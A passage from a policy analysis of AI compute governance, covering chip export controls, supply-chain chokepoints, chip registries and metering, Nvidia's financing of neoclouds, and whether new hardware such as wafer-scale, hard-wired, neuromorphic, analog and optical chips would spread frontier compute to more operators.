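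High prices can also keep inefficient operators in business. If an hour of GPU time costs a large operator $2.00 to provide and a small one $2.40, both make money at $2.60, but the small one loses money once the price falls below $2.40. By December 2026, The Information had run a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, so small operators may already be under this pressure. A small operator that has already bought its chips can keep renting them out as long as the price covers power and staff. But if it can't repay its loans, its creditors may sell the chips, quite possibly to a larger company.

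## Control through chip vendors compared with control through operators

A neocloud can start up only if someone sells it chips, so a government can influence operators through chip vendors. Those vendors depend on a few factories, which depend on a few makers of chipmaking machines. A government can intervene at any point in this supply chain, or it can wait until the chips are running and deal with the operator.

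### From lithography to the data center

ASML delivers only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet lithography machines a year, so the Dutch government can license each export individually, and it has kept the machines out of China. An export decision takes years to affect the supply of compute, because a factory has to install a machine and refine its production process before it can sell any chips. ASML's engineers also service the machines regularly, so a government could stop these visits to reduce the output of machines already delivered.

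TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. A government can tell a foundry which customers to refuse, but a customer can hide who a chip is for. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a TSMC chip inside, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

A few months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced production line is a restricted data-center chip. They can overcome the presumption if the US government has approved or authorised the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)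 later gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. Its November 2026 rule narrowed the other exceptions, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

Packaging companies join the processor to stacks of fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in quantity. The finished chips go to a vendor such as Nvidia, which knows its direct customers and needs a licence for some exports. Only the operator, at the end of the chain, can see whose jobs the chips are running. A control on ASML or TSMC therefore involves very few firms and affects data centers in many countries, but it can't target dangerous training runs without also affecting harmless work such as weather forecasting.

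### Control at the sale and control during use

A government controls chip vendors mainly at one point, when it grants or refuses a licence. Ansari points out that export controls depend on officials being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale and detect diversion through third countries. Officials must also be able to stop restricted companies from renting equivalent compute or combining many weaker chips, but the controls don't give them any of these abilities.

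A control on operators lasts as long as the machines run, and the government that imposes it can reverse it. For example, a government can order a cloud company to suspend a customer's account and restore it days later. But the government needs jurisdiction over the operator, whereas the United States can stop Nvidia from supplying a data center almost anywhere.

Refusing new sales can also weaken an operator that already has chips relative to its competitors, but it does not prevent a particular training run on those chips. Suppose a company owns 1 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, and the world total triples in a year. If the company can't buy any more, its share falls to 1.7%, but it could still complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about 17 days at 34% utilisation.

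The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to extend control beyond the sale of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers later changes in use, so a data center that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold may need a licence even if its owner had no part in the original export. A data center that was already serving them and misses the 90-day deadline for a licence will "face future export restrictions". That threat works only while the operator wants more American chips and can't buy good substitutes.

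Officials also have to find out what happened to the chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of a Singapore investigation into chip diversion, and that lawmakers are examining whether American officials mishandled it.

The rule may also affect who becomes an operator. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian neocloud would need a licence for chips that Amazon could bring into Malaysia without one. Tighter control of vendors could therefore leave American hyperscalers with more of the region's compute.

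### Total Processing Performance

Export rules need a way to decide which chips are powerful enough to restrict. The American measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per operation

The formula has a 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, the score stays the same because the chip works twice as fast on half as many bits.

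The first controls, in October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions of its chips with slower links in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test. The strictest category now covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also have a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density threshold stops vendors from avoiding the limit by cutting a large chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,956, but it would still be covered because its density would be the same as the whole chip's, about 19.

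Since January 2026, officials have reviewed some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth (the rate at which the processor can read from main memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

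| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Licence policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of refusal |

Applicants must also have an independent American laboratory test samples of the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. If Americans had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, about half as much compute as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The recipient must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any who are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose owners are. Through these last conditions, the government uses the vendor's licence to impose duties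 on an operator.

The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year, which a small staff could handle. Large sales had not followed by November, when Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center compute in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

Like the H100-equivalent, TPP measures only peak arithmetic, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, shows how much this can miss. It scored about 2,368, only 15% of the H100's score, but its memory was faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second. When a language model answers one user at a time, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters for each new token. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, so the most tokens per second that each chip could produce would be

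- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48

The H100 regains its lead when it serves many users at once, because it reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. In April 2025, the US government began requiring licences for the H20 as well.

The newer limit on DRAM bandwidth would restrict a future chip that resembled the H20 but had much faster memory, but it only works on chips that use DRAM. Groq, a chip company whose technology Nvidia has licensed, stores model data in SRAM, a faster kind of memory inside the processor. A recent version of its chip can read about 150,000 gigabytes per second, but because its DRAM bandwidth is zero, the limit would never restrict it. Each chip holds so little data, however, that a large model needs hundreds of them.

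Peak figures also ignore utilisation. If two chips each have a TPP of 20,000 but one reaches 50% utilisation and the other 20%, the first does two and a half times as much work. TPP, like the draft treaty's measure of speed, may also have no clear meaning for analogue machines, which compute with continuous quantities. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control. Officials would need to do this more often if chip designs became more varied.

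### Registries, location checks and metering

A chip registry would let a government track chips after they are sold. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry as a possible measure. In a simple version, each chip would have a unique serial number, the vendor would record the first buyer, and every later owner would report a resale. Inspectors could then visit a data center and compare a sample of its chips with the registry. If 1% of the chips at a large site were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would detect at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

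Location verification would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow connection can make an honest operator's chips look too far away, but a smuggler can't make a signal travel faster than the fibre allows. A smuggler could still extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server. The check also doesn't show who is using a chip, so one in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing was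 renting it.

On-chip metering would go further and make the vendor's control continuous. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which small security blocks on the chip keep a usage allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation. When the allowance ran out, the operator would need a new licence. Ten thousand such blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor all data going to and from the AI chip. A third, the cheapest, would adapt the H100's existing performance counters, but Ansari considers it the weakest against cheating because the counters are accessible through the chip's firmware.

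Nobody has built a working prototype of a full metering system. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to 4 years to develop one and another 4 years to deploy it widely. Fast growth in compute might shorten deployment. If the world's compute keeps tripling each year and every new chip includes metering, older chips will make up only a ninth of the total after two years. But the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would still be enough for many frontier training runs.

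All these methods depend on the vendor, which has to put the keys or meters into its chips and keep the sales records. An agreement with Nvidia would cover about two-thirds of new compute at the company's present share. If buyers moved to another vendor, the government would lose track of the new chips unless it got that vendor to build in compatible features. This would be harder with twenty new vendors, and could be impossible if the main one were in an uncooperative country. By contrast, an inspector who can enter the data center can count machines from any vendor.

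### Chokepoints under different changes of hardware

A company that designed a better AI chip and had TSMC make it would end Nvidia's dominance without weakening governments' hold over TSMC and ASML. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are already large-scale examples of chips that compete with Nvidia's but depend on TSMC. TSMC would still have to apply the foundry rule to a start-up's chips, and officials could learn of a new vendor from its first large order with TSMC, before it had sold any chips.

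A device made on an older production line could bypass both Nvidia and TSMC. Many foundries run older lines, which don't need extreme ultraviolet machines and can use lithography machines from ASML's competitors Nikon and Canon. The foundry presumption would not apply if the line was older than 16 nanometres and used conventional flat transistors. Most chips from such lines are far too slow for frontier AI, so the loophole would matter only for a device that did not need the smallest transistors, which may be true of some proposed optical and analogue designs.

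| Change | Control through ASML | Control through TSMC | Control through Nvidia | Control through operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new vendor's chip, made by TSMC | Remains | Remains | Lost | Remains if buyers stay few |
| Google and Amazon replace Nvidia's GPUs with their own chips | Remains | Remains | Lost | Remains, with perhaps fewer operators |
| A Chinese vendor and foundry replace American and Taiwanese ones | Weakened | Lost | Lost | Remains within each government's jurisdiction |
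| A competitive device from older production lines | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Lost | Remains if the device still favours large installations |

Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated chip manufacturing makes hardware controls feasible is getting shorter, while the most useful controls may take years to develop. The table suggests that this warning applies more to supply-chain controls than to operator controls. But operator controls would also weaken if a device from older lines were cheap and useful in small numbers, because many more companies could then buy and run it.

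### Nvidia's effect on the number of operators

The number of operators may depend partly on a vendor's decisions. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* added up the company's support for new data centers. According to the breakdown in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments as of its July quarter, and had invested or agreed to invest over $7 billion in AI cloud companies.

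Nvidia promises a landlord that it will pay the rent if a neocloud defaults, which makes the building easier to finance. It also promises to buy some of a neocloud's computing capacity, so lenders can count on at least one paying customer. Its investments help cover the part of a project's cost that banks will not fund.

Nvidia's report for the quarter to October 2026 listed $102 billion in cloud and data-center lease commitments, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds, according to Tunguz. These figures may not cover the same items as the July total, so comparing them doesn't establish whether Nvidia's support shrank. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income that quarter, about twice its direct commitments to neoclouds, so it could afford to continue such support.

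Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) describes how Nvidia aggressively financed AI start-ups and neoclouds under Jensen Huang. His successor, finance chief and interim chief executive Colette Kress, announced stricter terms. Neoclouds would have to bring their own capital and buildings that already had power, and Nvidia would be "selective" in its support. A policy change at one vendor can thus affect dozens of operators at once.

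The terms became stricter when neoclouds were already having trouble raising money. Parekh reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15–20% in one week in October and that yields on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%. Borrowing $10 billion for equipment over five years at 15% interest means yearly payments of $2.98 billion, 29% more than at 5%. Companies with their own cash or cheaper credit can keep buying chips, so less help from Nvidia would probably favour the hyperscalers. Tunguz thinks this would hurt Nvidia too, by making it depend more on customers that design their own chips.

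A vendor can also use a financial guarantee to defend its position against new hardware. In August 2026 Nvidia announced its largest guarantee, $105 billion for OpenAI's PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, and OpenAI promised in return to use only Nvidia equipment there. Kress said in November that the guarantee takes effect only once the financing, land, power and purchases of compute are under way. If the promise holds, OpenAI could not install a better chip from another vendor at one of the largest planned sites, even if it wanted to.

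A government could also use this influence by requiring Nvidia to support only operators that register their clusters and verify their customers' identities. Nvidia's knowledge of the operators' sites and debts would help it check that they comply. But Nvidia profits from every chip it sells, so it would have the same conflict of interest as a cloud provider policing its best customer. The requirement would also have little effect on hyperscalers, which don't need Nvidia's guarantees.

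### Vendors that operate their own chips

When Google installs its own TPUs in an American data center, it doesn't sell or export them, so a control at the point of sale would not apply. Google also supplies both the count of chips it runs and the record of how many it acquired. With Nvidia's chips, an inspector can compare the operator's inventory with Nvidia's sales.

The foundry can supply the missing independent record. A standard silicon wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI chips, so a million chips require roughly 17,000 wafers, and more once defects are included. An auditor could compare TSMC's deliveries with the number of chips Google or Amazon declared. This check would be rough, because the share of defective chips is a trade secret and varies over time, but it could still reveal a large undeclared cluster.

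A vendor that also operates chips can sell them to competitors or keep them. If Google kept its best TPUs, control over Google as an operator would cover all of them. Selling them widely, as Google has begun to do through Broadcom's deliveries to Anthropic, creates more operators but also creates sales that a government can license. Nvidia has agreed to acquire the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer, which would change its business too.

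### Huawei as an alternative vendor

Huawei designs AI chips, sells them and runs a cloud business. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes Huawei's current chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. The United States can't refuse a licence for a sale between Huawei and a data center in Beijing. In May 2025, American officials warned that even using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate export rules, because the chips were probably made with American technology. The warning may deter a company that does business in the United States, but it is unlikely to deter one that American rules already cut off from Nvidia's best chips.

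Control through operators depends much less on which vendor made the chips. The Chinese government can inspect data centers in China whether they contain Huawei or Nvidia chips, and Malaysia can do the same on its own territory. A treaty between the United States and China could therefore cover Huawei's chips. Without Chinese cooperation, American officials would have neither Huawei's sales records nor access to the data centers.

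The threat to stop selling chips also weakens as substitutes improve. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling as a risk of compute governance, meaning that countries respond to controls by building separate supply chains. American rules for exports used in supercomputers and chip factories partly account for substitutes by providing for case-by-case review if a foreign product outside the controls can do the same job.

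Huawei is not yet a full substitute for Nvidia. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has been falling even with Huawei as their main supplier. SMIC's lack of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines probably limits how many competitive chips it can make for Huawei. If so, control over ASML still works in China even though control over Nvidia has lost much of its force there. But American companies' enormous spending would also have lowered China's share, so the decline alone doesn't show how much the restrictions contributed.

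## Which hardware changes could spread frontier compute

New hardware could change how the world's compute is divided among operators, or it could change what an operator with little compute can do. A more efficient chip that everyone can buy at the same price lets such an operator do more, but doesn't change its share of the world's compute.

### A chip ten times as efficient

Suppose a new chip does ten times as much work as an H100 per watt and per dollar, and its maker sells it to anyone. A training run that took 20 megawatts would then take 2. The table compares an operator with 2 megawatts of chips to one with 1,000 times the budget and power. It shows the largest run each could do in 90 days at 34% utilisation.

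| Chips | Small operator, 2 megawatts | Large operator, 2,000 megawatts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 |
| New chips | 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1,000 |

The ratio stays the same because each operator's compute is its budget B multiplied by the compute that a dollar buys, k. An operator's share of the total is

kB₁ ÷ (kB₁ + kB₂ + kB₃ + …)

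and k cancels out. The concentration ratio and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index are therefore unchanged. These measure relative concentration. But the small operator's absolute capability has grown tenfold. With H100s it could not reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and now it can do a run more than seven times that size.

Policies that work through a few large companies depend on those companies' share of the world's compute. If five operators own 71% of it before and after a hardware change, auditing those five still covers 71%. A threshold that rises with the frontier would also cover about as many developers as before, provided the leading labs used the new chips to train models ten times larger, just as they have put past savings into larger models.

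Fixed thresholds and bans depend on absolute capability. At 2025 prices, the 3,800 H100s needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days cost about $120 million. Enough of the new chips to do the same training would cost $12 million, so many more companies could afford them. If a certain amount of training produces a dangerous model, Google's new ability to train a much larger one does not help a regulator.

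Power monitoring would also become less effective. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 700 kilowatts instead of 7 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of the larger size is probably fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about the smaller size. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or an average of 150 kilowatts. With the new chip, the same training would need only 15 kilowatts.

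A chip that used less energy but was no cheaper to buy would help small operators much less. An H100 costs about $31,000 and, running constantly for five years, uses about $2,500 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cutting its power use by 90% would save about 7% of the combined cost, plus something on cooling and buildings. The operator could manage with a smaller grid connection but would still have to pay for the chips.

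### Properties that favour small or large operators

Hardware changes operators' shares of frontier compute only if it reduces an advantage of being large. The most direct way is to shrink the smallest installation that works efficiently, because a company with $50 million can't buy a twentieth of a $1 billion machine. A low price per unit helps for the same reason. Low power use and air cooling let a company put the machines in a building it already has.

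The need for fast links between chips favours large installations, and matters more for training than for inference. A device that many foundries can make will probably have more vendors, and so more companies willing to sell to small buyers. Hardware that can run models but not train them could increase the number of companies offering AI services without adding any that can train a frontier model.

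Even hardware with all the right properties might increase the number of operators far more than it reduced the largest firms' share of compute. Suppose it led 1,000 new companies to spend $50 million each on compute in a year. Their $50 billion would be about 6% of the total if Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta carried out their capital plans for 2026. But if the hardware were also the tenfold chip in the example, each new company could do a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A regulator enforcing a ban would then have 1,000 more companies to watch.

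### Wafer-scale chips and on-chip memory

Groq and its competitor Cerebras both keep a model's parameters in SRAM on the processor, which saves fetching them from separate memory for each token. Cerebras fits more SRAM by making a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, according to *28th August 2024* (Willison, 2024).

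*Taalas HC1* reports that, for a single user of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, Cerebras produces about 2,000 tokens per second and Groq about 600. Figures in 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026) imply about 350 for an Nvidia GPU. The higher speeds help anyone who needs quick answers, but they overstate the newer chips' advantage in total output because a GPU serves many users at once.

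On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so large models need many chips. The table gives the approximate number needed just to hold a model with a trillion parameters.

| Chip | Chips needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 13 | 80 gigabytes per chip, 8-bit parameters |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 23 | 44 gigabytes per chip, 8-bit parameters |
| Taalas HC2, hard-wired for one model | 50 | 凤凰网's projection |
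| Groq | At least 2,000, plus dozens of GPUs | 凤凰网 |
| IBM NorthPole | About 3,700 | Scaled up from IBM's plan for a 120-billion-parameter model, 4-bit parameters |

Twenty-three WSE-3s contain as much silicon as about 1,300 H100s. An operator needs many customers to keep either that many wafers or 2,000 Groq chips busy, so on-chip memory probably favours medium-sized and large operators for the largest models. It may still help a smaller company run a small model that fits on one wafer, because the company wouldn't need to link many chips.

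Wafer-scale chips are already commercial products. Cerebras is publicly traded and sells cloud access and machines that customers install themselves, according to AMD, which has developed an inference system with it. Cerebras's machines can also train models, so of the designs discussed here, they come closest to replacing GPUs.

### Chips hard-wired for one model

The Canadian company Taalas goes further and builds the model into the chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes how Taalas encodes a model's parameters in the chip's transistors, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. A small amount of SRAM holds users' conversations and minor adjustments to the model.

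Taalas says its first chip generates over 17,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 8B. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), the company claims this is 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, at a tenth of the power. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) adds that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as Cerebras's. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas had to round its parameters to between 3 and 6 bits. This clearly made the answers worse, according to *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for the company as a contractor.

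Each chip can run only the model it was built for. Taalas says a new model requires changing two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and that it can finish a new design in about two months. Each model still has a fixed cost. If that cost were $10 million, it would add $10,000 to the price of each chip in a batch of 1,000, but only $100 in a batch of 100,000. Hard-wiring therefore suits models that many people will use for a long time.

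A chip company could spread this cost over many small customers who wanted the same open model, which would increase the number of operators running such models. A lab with a secret model would have more reason to keep the chips in a few data centers it trusted, since every chip would contain a copy of the parameters. In both cases, the number of companies able to train a model would stay the same.

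The technology is at an early stage. The first chip was a demonstration, and the second, HC2, is designed for models of about 20 billion parameters. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026. AMD plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs. 凤凰网 describes an arrangement in which GPUs would process users' prompts and Taalas chips would generate the answers. AMD (2026) expects to build complete systems this way, which sound more like equipment for existing data centers than a product for small firms.

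### NorthPole and other neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the brain. Many use brief signals called spikes, and each circuit works only when a spike arrives. IBM's NorthPole instead runs in regular clock cycles and computes with whole numbers. It mainly borrows the idea of keeping memory and computation together, so each of its 256 cores has its own memory and arithmetic circuits.

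Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* by dividing a 3-billion-parameter language model among 16 cards. Each of the model's 14 main layers had its own card, and the output layer took two. The parameters stayed on the cards, and for each token a card only had to pass 4,096 numbers to the next one, so the links between cards could be fairly slow.

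The 16 NorthPole cards produced 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts. Their advantage over GPUs depended heavily on how many requests the GPU handled at once.

| Chip and number of simultaneous requests | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 28 | 42.2 | |
| H100, 1 | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100, 16 | 4.78 | 8.8 times |
| L4, a low-power Nvidia GPU, 64 | 19.2 | 2.2 times |

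A company paying for its own electricity would rarely run an H100 for one request at a time, so the lower figures are more useful. Even those may overstate NorthPole's advantage, because Appuswamy and colleagues used a single power figure for each GPU at every setting, and NorthPole did more of its work in 4-bit numbers. But NorthPole was made on a 12-nanometre process and the GPUs on 4- and 5-nanometre processes, so a newer NorthPole would probably do better.

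A year later, *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) described a single rack of 288 NorthPole cards that used standard servers, ordinary networking and air cooling, and drew about 30 kilowatts. The rack could run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each serving 28 users. Many companies could install one in a server room they already had, and GlobalFoundries can make the chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Of the hardware in this section, NorthPole is best suited to small operators running small models.

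NorthPole's advantages fade as models grow. A 120-billion-parameter model would take 440 cards in two racks, and at the same rate a trillion-parameter model would fill about 13 racks. NorthPole also can't train models, so IBM's researchers needed eight H100s for two weeks just to adapt the 8-billion-parameter model to it.

The chip remains a research prototype. Modha (2026), who led its development at IBM, draws on that experience in *False Positives and False Negatives* to explain why chip designers check their work so carefully. A mistake in a finished design means losing "a year and the budget". Few small firms could survive that, which may limit the number of vendors even when an old production line is good enough. Modha announced in August 2026 that he was running a new start-up, but did not say what it would make.

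Spiking chips have shown much larger energy savings, but only on far simpler tasks. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) reports that Intel's Loihi 2 used about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while a GPU used 10–30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much. This is weak evidence of how much energy such chips would save when running a frontier language model. The paper also reports that manufacturers make these chips in small batches, with high engineering costs and unsolved problems in scaling them up.

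### Analog and optical processors

An analog chip uses physics to do the multiplication. It stores each parameter as the conductance of a tiny device in a grid and feeds in the model's data as voltages. The current through a device is its conductance times the voltage, and currents that meet on the same wire add up. If two devices have conductances of 2 and 3 and receive voltages of 4 and 5, the wire carries 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The grid does all these sums at once, without moving the parameters. This is one form of in-memory computing. Digital versions put ordinary arithmetic circuits inside the memory.

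However, currents are noisy, and the chip has to convert data from digital to analog and back. A grid with N rows and N columns needs about 2N conversions for N² multiplications, so a larger grid does more multiplications per conversion but can also accumulate more error. Noise is a particular problem in training, which depends on very small adjustments to the parameters.

An IBM analog chip from 2023 performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, about four times the H100's rated 8-bit efficiency. Researchers stored a 45-million-parameter speech-recognition model on five of these chips. At that density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 110,000 chips. IBM Research's *AI Hardware* still presents analog AI as a research project.

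Optical processors apply the same idea to light. The brightness of a beam represents one number, a component that lets through part of the beam multiplies it by another, and a detector adds several beams together. In 2025 the company Lightmatter demonstrated an optical processor that ran standard image and language models at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with the H100's rated 1.4 trillion. The demonstration showed that optical processors can run real models accurately, but it gave operators no reason to replace their GPUs. Optical links that carry data between chips are closer to wide use, and they would help large operators by making large clusters work better.

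If analog or optical processors become competitive, they could be made on older production lines and use little power, which would help small operators. But nobody knows how large an efficient installation would be or whether these processors could train a frontier model, so any prediction of their effect on concentration is a guess.

### Whether rules based on FLOP miss new hardware

Kashif and colleagues argue that compute thresholds don't work for neuromorphic systems, because spikes are not floating-point operations and the chips do useful work with very few of them. A powerful system could therefore escape regulation. Their main numerical evidence is NorthPole's 73-fold energy advantage over an H100 handling one request at a time.

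NorthPole is a poor example for this argument. Its designers rate the 288-card rack at 60 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 30 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues propose registering clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so a single rack would have to be registered. Kashif and colleagues also suggest that NorthPole needs roughly a hundredth as many operations as the H100, but a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion operations per token on either chip. NorthPole saves energy mainly by moving less data, as Appuswamy and colleagues acknowledge.

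The legal thresholds also apply to training, which happens on other hardware. IBM trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. By the usual rule, that took 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator could count those operations regardless of which chip later ran the model.

Kashif and colleagues make a stronger argument about how hardware is measured. The 16 cards in IBM's test equal 1.7 H100-equivalents by rated speed, but they produced as many tokens as eight H100s handling 16 requests each. A register that counted H100-equivalents would have understated their usefulness for inference about fivefold. Export rules based on peak arithmetic speed have the same weakness. A spiking chip that kept learning while in use would be a bigger problem, because there would be no separate training run to measure.

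Kashif and colleagues propose that vendors publish the energy their chips use per answer on a standard test. This would help a regulator estimate how much work a machine does based on its electricity consumption. Regulators would still need to measure total compute, because an efficient chip could be in a phone or in a data center with a million such chips. The group also suggests recording how often a chip changes its own parameters, which would show whether a supposedly finished model was still learning.

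Another option is to track each kind of hardware separately, with its own measures and its own forecast of improvement. The case for this is strong, because even well-optimised GPU jobs typically reach only 35–50% of the chip's peak speed, and no single unit works well for rating a Taalas chip, which is dozens of times faster than a GPU on one model and useless for everything else. Forecasts based on GPUs alone could also miss a sudden improvement in another design.

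Separate measures are harder to use in law. Each new kind of chip would need its own test, and companies would have an incentive to choose the category with the loosest limit. Methods for recognising AI jobs would also need to change. Ansari mentions one that measures the share of multiply-accumulate operations among a chip's instructions, but a chip that multiplies with light may not issue such instructions. A regulator overseeing five operators could handle these differences by testing samples of their machines. With 500 operators, it would probably want one simple rule, even a less accurate one.

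A reasonable compromise would be to keep measuring training runs on digital hardware in FLOP, and to rate machines separately for training and inference based on measured performance. That would cover everything on sale at scale in 2026. Analog, optical and spiking machines could wait until one is large enough to matter.

### Likely effects on the number of operators

Nobody has measured how any of these designs affects the number of operators. The table marks an effect as an inference if it follows from published performance or arithmetic, and as conjecture if it depends on hardware that does not yet exist at a useful scale.

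| Hardware | Can it train models? | Likely effect on the number of operators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chip with ten times the compute per dollar, sold to all | Yes, in the example | Shares unchanged; many more operators able to do a run of a given size | Inference |
| Wafer-scale chips | Yes | Slightly more for small models; few for the largest | Inference |
| Groq's on-chip-memory design | No, only runs them | Fewer for large models, because each needs thousands of chips | Inference |
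| Chips hard-wired for one model | No, only run them | More running popular open models; no more training | Conjecture |
| NorthPole | No, only runs them | More running small models, if a company sells it | Conjecture |
| Spiking chips | On small tasks | More on devices outside data centers; little effect on frontier compute | Conjecture |
| Analog in-memory chips | Not at frontier scale | More, if they become dense and accurate enough | Conjecture |
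| Optical processors | Not at frontier scale | Unclear; older production lines could mean more, large machines fewer | Conjecture |

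## Whether today's large operators would capture new hardware

Even hardware that suited small operators could end up mostly in large data centers. Amazon or Google could design a similar machine, buy the company that invented it, or order most of that company's output. Today's largest operators would then have captured the new hardware, meaning they ran most of the machines, whoever designed or sold them.

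### Theories of who gains from a new technology

The economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, explains why inventors often earn so little from their inventions. Rivals may be able to copy an invention, and the inventor may lack the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as factories, service staff and sales channels. Some of these assets are generic and work for many products, so an inventor can buy or rent them on the open market. Others are specialised to the invention, and their owners can demand a large share of the profit.

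Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and could copy the scanner's main features. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

An AI chip's complementary assets include software, networks, customers and buildings with enough power. Teece's theory therefore predicts that large operators will gain most from a chip that is easy to imitate. A powered building is generic by his definition because it suits many kinds of machine. An entrant should therefore be able to rent one, but in practice entrants have to wait for grid connections. Teece calls an asset a bottleneck if its supply is fixed, and the owners of bottlenecks can take much of the profit. The hyperscalers'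 advantage in sites therefore depends on power staying scarce. If a start-up with an easily copied chip and no data centers became one of the largest operators, that would be evidence against the theory.

Teece's theory is about profit, which is only indirect evidence of who will run the machines. Nvidia, for example, makes most of its money from chips that run in other companies' data centers.

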